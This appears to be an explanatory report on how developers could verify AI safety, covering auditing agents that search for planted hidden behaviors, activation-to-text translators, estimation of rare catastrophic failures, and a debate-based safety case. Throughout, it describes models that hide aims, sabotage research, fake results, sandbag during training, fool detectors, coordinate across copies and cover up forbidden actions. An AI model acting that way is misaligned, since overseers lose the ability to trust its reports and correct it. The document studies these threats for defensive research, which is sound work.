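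The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behavior. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
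| Many raw texts for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that force the model's opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, the automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful versions, another AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, those techniques barely helped. Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the models trained on documents, but made little difference on models trained on conversations. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, couldn't separate it from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

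Success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behavior. The best tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned it from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Its advantage over ordinary chat mostly disappeared on models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. These figures don't measure how easily a developer could find a behavior that arose by accident in ordinary training.

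Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and auditors who find such aims 58 percent of the time find nothing. If the auditors never raise false alarms, the chance of a hidden aim falls to about 4.5 percent, which is useful but far from conclusive. The calculation also assumes that the 58 percent rate applies to the new model, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured it on models well behind the best of 2026. Their investigator was also probably more capable than the models it investigated, whereas auditors of a very strong model would probably be less capable than that model.

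### Translating internal activity into words

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced new priorities. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into simple components and working out how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

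Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Monitoring written reasoning is becoming less dependable, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking then. Fully explaining how a model works has proved hard, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

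*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the pattern.

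This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. But the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Developers need to know about such cases to judge how far to trust good test results.

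Developers can build a new translator from each new model instead of using one trained on its predecessor. But their reasons for trusting the technique come from Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If a later model's translations looked sensible but were wrong, developers would need another way to find out. A translator that begins as a copy of a misaligned model might also share some of its faults.

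By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. Smith reported that month in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose problems directly relevant to making AGI go well and measure their progress by experiment.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding networks in full. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which would make single neurons nearly impossible to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. The best-known example was the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture,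 with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not reveal whether the model was deceptive, because deception would depend on how groups of neurons work together. But researchers would have a much better starting point, since they could study a new network directly without first training a second model to untangle it.

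### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without having to observe it first. Testing alone would take far too many trials when failures are very rare.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million trials in total.

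This estimate is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If the same rare inputs triggered all three, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. NASA made a similar assumption when it multiplied the reliability figures of the Saturn V's parts. ARC wants to derive such facts from the structure of the network, which would be much better than assuming them.

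Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose words, or pieces of words, that a model would produce on somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random testing within that limit would usually not have produced the chosen output even once.

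Some methods search for inputs that produce the rare output, then weight the results to correct for the search. If a tester makes the right inputs a thousand times more common than normal, each success counts as only a thousandth of one. Other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One splits each recorded pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 patterns into over four billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output.

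Both approaches beat random testing, and searching worked better, but it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A misaligned model might similarly wait for a sign of real power that no tester could fake before misbehaving.

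Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events by recombining the two parts of each pattern, which are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which developers would not have for a real model.

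Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last. The method usually beat the older extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is probably safer when looking for a catastrophe. These experiments also used small models.

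ARC has since turned to simpler networks, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research. It now works on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can estimate anything about a network at least as well by reasoning from its structure as by running it on random inputs.

The structural estimate must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network gives the answer 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A tester would guess that it nearly always gives 1, but ARC's kind of estimator would count only those hundred answers until it found a reason in the network for the others to be the same. Developers need this caution with a model that behaves well only in tests.

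*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that ARC's approach works for one kind of network. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are simple networks made of successive layers, and the ones in this paper were untrained, with random weights. ARC has also made progress on trained MLPs with two layers. It is still far from handling a frontier model, which has far more layers and whose dangerous behavior, if any, comes from training.

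*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, reports that ARC hopes to find the structure that training puts into a network but does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, and less recently on defining what a good outcome is. It also expects to have to watch all of a model's training, because the structure of a finished network could in theory be undetectable by any practical inspection. A company would therefore have to plan to use the method before training began.

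The plan may also end up relying on weaker models. It needs a detector to decide which outputs are catastrophic, and *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical one built from several copies of GPT-5. A smarter model might find ways to fool it. ARC has ideas for dealing with this, but without them the estimate would leave out the probability that the model fools the detector.

### A safety case built on debate

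*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a slightly superhuman AI is honest enough for a particular job. In its example, an AI company uses a model for its own research. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the company then resets the data center. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

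The company trains the model by having two copies of it debate. One copy answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The debate follows one disputed claim down to a point simple enough for a person to judge. In practice, though, a model that imitates human judges would do much of the judging. Training rewards the copies according to the outcome. If the rules are right, a dishonest copy should lose because its opponent can expose the flaw in its argument.

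The argument for safety has four steps:

1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can.
2. A model that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because debates continue to check the model's work and the company keeps retraining it.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Step 1 fails if the model avoids certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to estimate how well the model should be able to do from the best of many attempts by a trusted model, which would probably be a predecessor.

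Step 2 must handle arguments with a flaw that neither copy can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues think a new form of debate avoids this problem, as long as small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. They leave the evidence for this condition blank. People must also judge the small claims without consistent bias, and some truths may be hard to defend by argument. For example, an experienced researcher may know that a project will fail without being able to prove it.

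Step 3 requires the company to retrain the model before errors build up. Step 4 works only if sabotage takes several bad actions. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a session, of which one is bad on average, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one session is about 1 in 9 million. But if the model can concentrate its bad actions in certain sessions, it could commit sabotage in as many as one session in ten with the same average. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the model to coordinate between sessions, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason similarly.

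The case does not cover a critical try, where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Step 4 is then false, and retraining afterwards comes too late for step 3. Buhl and colleagues hope the method could still make early AI researchers trustworthy enough to help align later systems, but they judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

This safety case is unusual because its central evidence is a theory about training, which could apply to a model stronger than any tested so far. The experiments behind it are limited, and most used simple debates about one set of reading passages. Debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit has not carried over to situations where debaters and judges had similar information.

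*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but alignment researchers have too often used them to justify a finished system. This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because it would shape how the company trains and monitors the model. However, the only hazard the sketch considers in detail is research sabotage.

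### Testing the checks on the new model

Developers could rely less on predecessors by testing each check on a copy of the new model. They could plant behaviors in copies and see whether auditors find them. If the auditors found all 30 independently planted behaviors, the developers could be 95 percent confident that the auditors miss less than about 10 percent of behaviors of that kind. To test a method for estimating how often rare events occur, they could compare its estimates with the observed rates of events just common enough to appear in random testing. They could test debate on questions whose answers they already know, and compare a world model's predictions with the effects of the new model's actions.

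Testing a tool on the new model itself would answer the objection that it has only been shown to work on an older one. It would not show that the tool finds faults nobody knew how to plant, or that estimates accurate for events common enough to observe are also accurate for much rarer ones. Planting a dangerous aim in a very strong model could itself be a critical try, so developers would have to plant harmless aims and assume that dangerous ones are no harder to find. The failure on Apollo 6 showed NASA's engineers which part to test in a vacuum, but developers would have to choose the right test before a critical try without such a failure to guide them.
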